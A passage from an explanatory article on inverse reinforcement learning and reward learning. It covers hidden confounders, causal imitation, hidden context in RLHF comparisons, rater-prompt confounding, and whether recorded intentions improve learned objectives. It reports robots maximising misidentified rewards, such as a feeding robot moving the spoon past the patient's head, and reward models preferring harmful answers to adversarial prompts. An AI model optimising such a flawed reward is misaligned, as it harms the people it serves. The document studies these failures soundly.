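Another approach is to study people in tasks where the reward is known, learn how they err, and apply that to other tasks. This assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. Records of who won would immediately distinguish the casinos, but they would be evidence about values only under the normative assumption that players want to win.

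### How much might be missing from the record

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that the people in the data are experts. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Someone who trusts the doctors would conclude instead that the records lack something important.

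Benac and colleagues ask how little hidden information would be enough to make every decision look right. Each patient or episode n has recorded observations x and actions a at times t. The method adds a hidden factor z_n for each episode and solves the following problem:

minimise over z and θ: sum over n of ‖z_n‖,

subject to: sum over n and t of d(a_nt, π*_θ(z_n, x_nt)) ≤ ζ.

θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, π*_θ is the best policy for that reward, d measures the mismatch between the recorded action and that policy, and ζ is the total mismatch allowed. If every z_n is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which may be unable to meet a strict limit. At the other extreme, z_n could encode the person's entire sequence of actions, which would explain everything and reveal nothing. The minimum is somewhere in between.

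The size of z_n has to mean something. If the reward simply multiplied z_n by an adjustable weight, the method could make z_n tiny by making the weight huge. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how it enters the reward:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + sum over k of κ(x, μ_k) · z_n,k,a.

The base reward r̄ is the same for everyone. Each κ is a bump centred on a point μ_k in the space of recorded observations, and z_n raises or lowers the reward of an action near that point. The method first fits the base reward with no hidden factors, then holds it fixed and finds the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining actions. This order prevents the method from attributing to hidden factors what the recorded data could explain alone.

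In three synthetic navigation tasks, the learner sees only the agent's position, while hidden information determines whether the expert turns left or right. The first task has one turn, the second has two turns that depend on the same hidden bit, and the third has two turns that depend on separate bits. The cancer simulator involves 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The learner receives 500 simulated demonstrations for each of these four tasks. The intensive-care data cover 1,684 real stays by patients with low blood pressure, who could receive fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

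The table shows the share of actions that each method matched. For navigation, the share includes only actions in places where the expert's path depends on hidden information.

| Task and recorded information | Ordinary method | With hidden factors | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
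| Navigation, two turns, two hidden bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

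In the navigation tasks, z grows with the amount of hidden information, not the number of turns. In the cancer simulator, z grows as the researchers hide more of the patient's state. When only the time was recorded, the largest adjustments came around months 3, 9 and 22, where the ordinary method predicted worst. In intensive care, adding variables that hardly predict treatment barely changed z, while adding all the recorded variables reduced it by more than half. The sizes of z can be compared only within a domain, because the rewards, number of bumps and episode length differ between domains.

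The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method fits each patient's z_n to that patient's own treatments. The result shows that the method can describe those decisions, but not that it could predict a new patient's treatment.

The method also can't distinguish missing information from inconsistency or error. If two intensive-care doctors treated identical patients differently out of habit, z would grow just as if they had noticed different symptoms. If the drinks and lights in the two casinos went unrecorded, the method would find hidden factors of the same size in both. It would correctly detect that something unrecorded sways the players, but the claim that it sways them towards the better machine is an assumption. A large z is therefore a good reason to look for missing variables or treat a data set cautiously, but it doesn't show that the experts were right.

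### Causal inverse reinforcement learning

A learner that only has to perform as well as an expert may not need to know what the expert values. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combining a causal graph with the demonstrations. They first show how the ordinary method can fail when the expert is always right.

A car horn U1 and the wind U2 are modeled as fair coin flips hidden from the learner. The learner sees Z = U1 XOR U2, which stands for the speed and position of the surrounding cars. The driver hears the horn and sets the action X equal to U1. The outcome is good when X equals Z XOR U2, which is the same as U1, so the driver always succeeds. Every recorded combination of X and Z led to a good outcome, which is consistent with a constant reward. A learner that infers this reward has no reason to prefer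 any action, and it succeeds half the time. It could not do better by observing only Z, because Z alone gives no information about U1.

To get a guarantee where one is possible, Ruan and colleagues set up a game between the learner and an adversary:

ν* = minimum over π of the maximum over M of (E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)]).

The learner picks a policy π. The adversary then picks the model M that maximises the expert's performance minus that of π, choosing from all the models that fit the causal graph, the demonstrations and anything else the learner knows about the reward. A learner can minimise the same kind of worst-case gap without a graph, and again a gap of zero or less means that π does at least as well as the expert.

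Searching through all these models directly would be very hard. The game becomes manageable if the learner could calculate any policy's average reward from the demonstrations had they included rewards. Ruan and colleagues prove that the average then has the form

E[Y | do(π)] = sum over x and z of E[Y | x, z] · ρ_π(x, z),

where x and z are the relevant actions and observations. The weight ρ_π(x, z) usually represents how often policy π would lead to each combination, and the learner can calculate it without knowing any rewards. The adversary now only has to choose a reward function r:

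ν* = minimum over π of the maximum over r of the sum over x and z of r(x, z) · (ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z)),

where ρ is how often each combination occurs under the expert. Existing algorithms, including GAIL, can solve this version.

The calculation is possible if the learner's inputs pass the sequential backdoor test for cloning, a graphical condition, and would fail it if any input were removed. This minimal form of the test is stricter than what cloning requires because the learner has to evaluate policies that the expert never used. An unnecessary input may do no harm if the learner responds to it exactly as the expert did, but the demonstrations may not show what would happen if the learner responded differently. Ruan and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches for usable sets of inputs when no set passes the backdoor test.

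In another of their examples, nothing is hidden. Z is a fair coin, the driver picks X at random, and the outcome is good when X and Z differ, so the driver succeeds half the time. The learner knows only that the reward has the form

r(x, z) = αx + βz − γxz, with 0 < α < γ,

where β is now just another unknown number. The driver earns (2α + 2β − γ) / 4 on average. A learner that always chooses the opposite of Z earns (α + β) / 2, which is γ / 4 more. The true values are α = β = 1 and γ = 2, so the learner succeeds every time.

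The learner never identifies α, β and γ, because the same policy is best for every allowed combination. The adversary picks the worst-case reward for the learner, not an estimate of what the driver wants. The guarantee therefore covers how well the policy performs, not whether the learned reward is true, and it would no longer apply if someone used that reward on a different road.

In this example, the assumption 0 < α < γ alone determines the better action for each value of Z. If the reward were unrestricted, the adversary could exploit any difference between the learner's results and the expert's, so the learner could do no better than reproduce the expert's results. In the casinos, none of the graphical conditions hold for a learner that can't see the drinks and lights. If it could see them, it could match the players, who win 15% of the time in the greedy casino.

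Ruan and colleagues compared their causal version of inverse reinforcement learning with cloning and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in four simulations, one of which used real motorway recordings with an invented reward. Their method earned the highest reward in all four. In the motorway simulation and a small synthetic one, ordinary cloning and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning both did worse than the expert. Their method's advantage over causal cloning came partly from information the researchers supplied about the reward, such as that it rises or falls steadily with the recorded variables.

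### Comparisons between AI outputs

Developers of chatbots often infer rewards from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual model of the comparisons is Bradley–Terry, which dates from 1952:

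P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so a hidden cause can make it fail in the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had.

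In their example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college, and the company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it to everyone is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per user on average. But users choose against seeing it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it at ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39 relative to the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

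If the low-income students gained only 1, the comparisons would be the same, but the average would be −0.6 and leaving the information out would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The standard method instead ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

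Borda count gives little weight to how strong people's preferences are. In one simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an option is worth either 2 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. The other options' values range from 0 upwards, and most don't depend on the context. Borda count ranks this option equal to one that is always worth 0.45, although its average value is 1. Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

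If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, as fluctuations in a rater's attention might, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. Problems arise when the context favours some options over others.

To detect it, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% with both. The drop shows that the combined data mix different standards, even though the model isn't given the standard each rater used.

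The mixture had practical effects. The researchers used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard model trained on both kinds of comparison did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which scored answers by the low end of the range, did so 13.4% of the time and was nearly as accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% versus 68.2%).

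### When raters write their own prompts

Hidden context becomes a confounder when it also affects what raters see. This happens easily because many companies collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as a causal problem in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers.

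Suppose that experts write 90% of the specialised prompts and other users write 90% of the everyday ones. Experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time, whatever the prompt. In the data, raters will choose the technical answer for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of specialised prompts and 26% of everyday ones. A reward model trained without information about who the raters are will learn to score technical answers higher on specialised prompts. A patient with no expertise who asks a specialised question about their own test results will get a technical answer, which users like them reject 80% of the time.

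If the company assigned prompts to raters at random, the raters would choose the technical answer half the time for both kinds of prompt. This would remove the false connection, but the reward model still could not predict which users want technical answers without information about the rater.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much matching raters to prompts matters, again using HH-RLHF. In the original data, raters who judged helpfulness saw mostly ordinary requests, and raters who judged harmlessness saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, and varied the share of training examples in which the prompt matched the rater's objective. At 50% there is no confounding, and at 100% it is complete.

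Every reward model received each rater's objective. The simple model only used it as an extra input. The adversarial model also learned to summarize the text in a way that made the objective hard for a second network to predict from the summary, which discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting choices on new examples, where guessing would score 50%.

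| Matched examples in training | Simple model, matched tests | Simple model, mismatched tests | Adversarial model, matched tests | Adversarial model, mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As confounding increased, both models improved on matched examples and got worse on mismatched ones. A developer who tested them only on data collected in the usual way would have seen accuracy rise. The adversarial model performed better when the training data contained some mismatched examples. Without any, it did no better than the simple model, because nothing in the data showed how one group of raters would judge the other group's prompts. The problem is harder in real systems, where a rater's objective is usually unknown.

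### Rewards that predict well and work badly

High accuracy can be misleading even without a confounder. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 artificial comparisons between simulated robots' movements, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
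|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth. This reward worked for the recorded movements, but a robot that maximised it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors "reward confusion", the reward-learning counterpart of causal confusion in behavioural cloning.

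One version of the feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when its reward model's inputs included everything the preferences depended on. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from those inputs, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, also without information about the food. The reward model therefore needed that information to learn the task from preferences, even though a robot could do the task without it.

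More recent work tries to supply such information by asking people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short explanation to each comparison, such as "avoids collisions", and use it to work out which features of a movement the preference was about. The same reason can apply in several tasks, so the learner can reuse what it has learned. When misleading correlations in the training data changed, their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives, and robots trained with them performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

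Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting raters' reasons, along with pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. The reasons, unlike the pairs, depend on raters understanding their own motives. Players in the greedy casino don't know that the lights influence them. If asked why they chose a machine, they would have to give some other reason, and the learner would build that reason into the reward.

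## Whether intentions make a learned objective more faithful

The players in the greedy casino can't say why they prefer a machine, but they can say which one they are about to play. For a learner, that answer is more useful than an invented reason. Whether it makes the learned objective more faithful to what players want depends on which failure we are worried about. There are three things to check:

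- Ranking: when someone assigns the actions, do the results come out in the order the objective predicts?
- Values: does a policy that maximises the objective serve everything people care about, including what nobody recorded?
- Stability: do the ranking and the benefit last when people or conditions change?

Recorded intentions help a great deal with ranking. They can't settle the question about values, and they can make an objective less stable.

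### What intentions add

Counterfactual randomisation distinguishes the greedy casino from the mirrored one, which is impossible from players' choices alone. If players want to win, a reward fitted to the results of this randomisation ranks the machines correctly in both casinos.

The same procedure could settle whether the doctors who give treatment A to a quarter of patients are making mistakes or responding to unrecorded blood pressure, a question that Benac and colleagues answer by assumption. Suppose the right treatment cures 80% of patients and the wrong one cures 40%, and treatment is randomised among the patients to whom doctors intend to give A. If the doctors are responding to blood pressure, A will cure 80% of these patients and B will cure 40%. If they are making mistakes, B will cure 80% and A will cure 40%. Comparing the cure rates would show which explanation is right without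 anyone measuring blood pressure.

Recording intentions loses no information, because averaging over them gives back the interventional reward, as Bareinboim and colleagues show. In the clinic example, where doctors intend treatment 1 for 80% of patients, the averages are

treatment 0: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%,
treatment 1: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% = 20%.

These averages match the randomised trial and rank the treatments correctly, unlike the clinic's own records. An adviser who later cannot ask about intentions can use the averages instead.

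This holds with enough data, but a rare intention leaves few people to compare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people share an unusual intention, and that by chance 25 of them take each of two actions. If the actions' true success rates are 55% and 45%, the estimated difference has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and the worse action will look better about a quarter of the time. Stensrud and colleagues warn that a rule estimated from limited data may do worse than the decisions people already make, and they leave methods for controlling that error to later work. Until such methods exist, a cautious learner could override people only where the evidence is strong.

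### A value that nobody recorded

An objective can rank actions perfectly by the recorded outcome and still make people worse off. The following case is an invented illustration, not one from the literature. In the greedy casino, going against a player's inclination raises the chance of winning by 0.30. Suppose that following the inclination also has a value v to the player, measured in wins, which nobody records. It might be the pleasure of the lights. Overriding the player then changes their welfare by

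0.30 − v,

which is a harm whenever v is more than 0.30.

Suppose 60% of players are mistaken and have v = 0, while the other 40% have v = 1. Always going against the inclination lowers average welfare by 0.10 (0.30 − 0.40 × 1 = −0.10), although the recorded gain is 0.30. The table compares this with other policies.

| Policy | Change in recorded wins per play | Change in true welfare per play |
|---|---|---|
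| Let players follow their inclination | 0 | 0 |
| Send everyone to the same machine | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Always go against the inclination | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Go against it only for mistaken players | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The policy with the best record does the most harm. A learner that ignored intentions and sent every player to the same machine would do half as much harm, because half of the players would happen to get the machine they wanted.

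More data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records of intentions, actions and wins would look the same as they do here if every player were mistaken. With more data, counterfactual randomisation would only estimate the same numbers more precisely. Learning v requires measuring something other than intentions, actions and wins. The mirrored casino avoids the harm only because its rule lets people do what they were going to do anyway.

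Experiments suggest that v is often above zero, if only because people like to decide for themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would succeed, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant would give up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap because the study measured beliefs separately. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, also found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

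A premium of this size wouldn't justify letting the greedy casino's players choose for themselves. A player willing to give up 15% of a 45% chance of winning to keep control would accept about a 38% chance, but players who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time. The premium could, however, outweigh the gain from an override that improves the recorded outcome by only a few points. People may also value a particular action much more than control in general.

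A doctor's intention may reflect the patient's values as well as medical facts. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* lists patients' preferences among what physicians know but databases omit. Suppose a doctor withholds an aggressive treatment because the patient would rather be at home. If the recorded outcome is survival, an intent-conditioned rule will count this decision as a medical error and recommend the treatment.

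The theory usually rules out such cases by assumption. In their physician example, Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the human and the software share one reward function and differ only in what they can observe, so any disagreement between the human and the software is about facts. The 2026 monograph discusses a trade-off between optimality and the machine's autonomy from human input, but the reward doesn't include a person's wish to make their own decisions.

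### When inclinations change

An intent-specific reward describes the people who have that intention now. With u for the hidden circumstances, such as the drinks and the lights,

E[Y_a | X = x'] = sum over u of P(u | X = x') · E[Y_a | u].

E[Y_a | u] depends on the machines, while P(u | X = x') depends on how people decide and can change even when the machines stay the same.

Suppose that some players work out what the casino is doing, and a share s of them start heading for the machine they used to avoid. If an adviser still sends everyone to the opposite machine, the players' win rate is 0.45 − 0.30s, compared with 0.15 + 0.30s if they are left alone. The advice therefore lowers the win rate once more than half of the players have learned, and cuts it from 45% to 15% when all of them have.

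Sobering up can have the same effect. A player might arrive drunk, so that the machines set the odds for a drunk player, and then drink coffee until they choose as a sober person would. They now choose the machine that isn't blinking, which is the right choice at those odds and wins 40% of the time. The adviser sends them to the blinking machine, which wins 20% of the time. If the sensors detected the change and the machines reset the odds, the old advice would still be right, because the link between the player's inclination and the odds would be preserved.

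Stensrud and colleagues contrast this with a rule based only on recorded characteristics, which also fails if a treatment's effects change but doesn't depend on how doctors form their intentions. They expect intentions to stay stable where a study confirms that doctors are right, but perhaps not where it finds them wrong. Advice to do the opposite of what doctors intend is therefore likely to go out of date soonest. It also takes the most away from people who had good reasons for their intentions.

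An adviser can even change an intention before anyone records it, so the recorded intention may reflect the advice. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews research in which algorithmic suggestions act as defaults that shift what people prefer. In radiology, how often doctors agree with an AI system depends on whether they see its results before or after making a provisional judgement.

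A more lasting remedy is to use intentions to find the hidden cause and then record the cause itself. Stensrud and colleagues suggest treating any gain from using intentions as a sign that such a cause exists. Investigators can then look for it by studying how people decide. In the greedy casino, this would lead to the rule "play the blinking machine if sober and the quiet one if drunk". Players who follow that rule win 45% of the time however their inclinations change, as long as the payouts and the mix of customers stay the same.

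### Impulses and considered preferences

A user's next click on an online platform reflects an inclination, which may not match the user's values, but most recommendation systems treat it as evidence of what the user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who ate the chips may have loved them, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

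Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Items are worth v̄ on average to system 2 until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. But with probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The user leaves only when system 2 has had enough and system 1 doesn't take over. It follows that

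expected items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

expected net value = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p).

Suppose that v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and system 2 wants ten items on average. Without impulses, a visit lasts ten items on average and is worth 5. If p rises to 0.8, the visit lasts 14 items but is worth only 1. If p stays at 0 and the platform instead offers better material, so that system 2 wants 14 items, the visit also lasts 14 items but is worth 7. If p rises to 0.9, a visit would be worth −4, and a user who foresees this stays away. The model can explain why engagement may climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

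Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour, not greed. They also warn against treating every appeal to impulse as harmful, since a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly distinguishes an item's lasting value from the immediate desire to choose it, and cites evidence that users regret some of their choices. In the simulations in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a far-sighted platform that aimed at users' benefit lost little engagement compared with one that aimed at engagement, and it benefited users considerably more. If real platforms resemble these simulations, they may lose little engagement by respecting users' considered preferences.

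All of this requires deciding which self to believe. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, had already criticized this kind of approach in economics. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining the psychology of how that agent thinks.

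Infante and colleagues give examples in which an inconsistency doesn't reveal which choice is the error. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug and asked about selling it had a median valuation of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money had a median of $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and they picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Hunger at the time of choosing is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar next week, but it doesn't follow that the workers really wanted an apple. Infante and colleagues add that a small child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake either, because the pleasure is real, even if a parent has good reason to limit the chocolate.

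They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated has made an error, since everyone can rank the tariffs by cost. This suggests that a learner could usefully ask whether the person would agree that the recorded outcome is the only difference between the options. Win rates rank the two slot machines just as prices rank tariffs if the player sees the machines as the same game, but not if the lights are part of the fun.

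*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies to the critique by defending the correction of people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to a standard of rationality that concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how they reason. In another reply, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) calls Sugden's version of the critique powerful and looks for a way to measure welfare that still respects people's own judgement. The dispute remains open, but a learner doesn't need to resolve it to treat a conflict between impulse and reflection as a reason to find out more before correcting either.

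### Ways to separate errors from values

Asking people after they have had time to reflect can tell us more. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Each participant built a news feed for an imaginary person, guided by that person's values. Participants considered the result more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement. They still kept some entertaining content, weighing accuracy and diversity against what would interest the reader.

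This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, and the participants were judging feeds they had made for somebody else. Nobody tested whether they would be happier using such a feed every day. Reflection also has biases. Infante and colleagues point out that people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

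Another way is to give people the information they lack and let them choose again. In the invented casino, an adviser could tell players that they would win 45% of the time by switching and 15% by staying. Those who were mistaken should switch, while those with v = 1 should stay. The economists used a related method in the quiz experiment, where they measured beliefs to separate a wrong belief from a taste for control. But changing a choice after advice doesn't prove that the first choice was an error, because the advice may have acted as a default.

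Influencing a decision can also work better than taking it over, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. A hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An adviser controls a prompt, the person's choice equals the prompt XOR U, and the result equals the choice XOR U, with 1 meaning success. If the adviser always sets the prompt to 1, U cancels out and the person always succeeds. If the adviser sets the choice directly, the result is a success only half the time. Leaving the final choice to the person lets the hidden information affect it, and also preserves whatever value the person places on deciding.

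Varying the stakes can show how large a value is. Suppose the casino multiplies the prize by four. Switching now gains 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 ordinary wins, so informed players with v = 1 should switch, although they would have stayed for the ordinary prize. Their behaviour places v between 0.30 and 1.2. The 8 to 15% premium for control is a similar measure of value. Players who don't know the odds might stay in both cases and seem to value the lights very highly, so this method works only if people have the relevant facts.

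Some evidence from robotics also suggests that varying the situation helps to infer rewards. *CRED* (2026) describes a method for designing environments in which people's preferences between two behaviours will be most informative. In three simulated tasks and a user study, the method inferred human rewards more accurately than existing methods. It wasn't designed to detect mistaken preferences, however, so the results support varying the situation in general more than doing so to detect mistakes.

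The simplest safeguard is to let people refuse an override. If everyone in the invented casino knew their own interests, the mistaken players would accept and the others would refuse, for an average gain of 0.18. In practice, some will get it wrong. If a share r of the mistaken players refuse and a share t of the others accept, the average change in welfare is

0.6 × (1 − r) × 0.30 − 0.4 × t × 0.70.

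Even if half of the mistaken players refuse and a tenth of the others accept, the gain is about 0.06, compared with a loss of 0.10 from overriding everyone.

People may also accept good advice more readily if they have the right to refuse it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the person values the action, likes being in control or doesn't trust the adviser. Stensrud and colleagues also note that once people can override the algorithm, its guarantee on the recorded outcome no longer applies. They say researchers studying such a system would need to record decision-makers' intentions before and after the advice.

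### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether recording people's intentions improves a learned reward. The tests of the intent-conditioned rule start with an outcome the researchers have already chosen, and the experiments on reward learning use choices, comparisons or demonstrations.

The nearest work uses "counterfactual" in other senses. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) adapted a reward model for robots using several sources of counterfactual data, including videos of people and sessions in which a person guided the robot by hand. Robots trained with the adapted rewards succeeded 60 to 73.3% of the time on average across three real tasks, compared with 40% for the original reward. This shows that a wider range of examples can improve a reward, but these sources don't record what a person was about to do before someone else chose the action.

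*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to infer what a human teacher intended. It assumes that the teacher has a sound policy in mind but carries it out imperfectly. The method adds actions that the teacher didn't take but may have intended, then looks for a simple policy that fits them. This makes sense when a teacher's hand slips on the controls. In the greedy casino, the players carry out their intentions perfectly but the intentions themselves are wrong, so recovering them more accurately wouldn't help.

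Researchers could test this directly by training two reward models on the same randomised actions and giving only one of them the recorded intentions. They would then compare the resulting policies on outcomes neither model had seen, such as people's satisfaction a month later or how often they refused an override. Repeating the comparison after people had learned how the system worked would show whether any benefit from the intentions lasted once people adapted.

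### When to copy, correct or ask

The right response depends on why the inclination and the outcome are related. Outcome data can show whether following an inclination improves the recorded result, but only further questions can show whether that result is what the person cares about. When the reason for the relationship is unclear, asking is usually safer, unless delay is dangerous or the person can't answer.

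| Source of confounding | What to do with the inclination | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows something the record omits | Copy: let the person's actual intention guide the action, since a clone without their information can't replace it | Whether people who get their intended action do better than others assigned the same action |
| A bias sways the person and is related to the outcome | Correct, but only while the pattern lasts, and let people refuse | Whether the person agrees that it is an error, and whether inclinations have changed |
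| A disturbance that nobody saw altered the action | Copy the intended action and correct for the disturbance in the recorded one | Whether the disturbance is really unrelated to the person's reasons |
| The person values something nobody measured | Ask, and add the answer to the objective before maximising it | Whether the preference survives reflection, accurate information and higher stakes |
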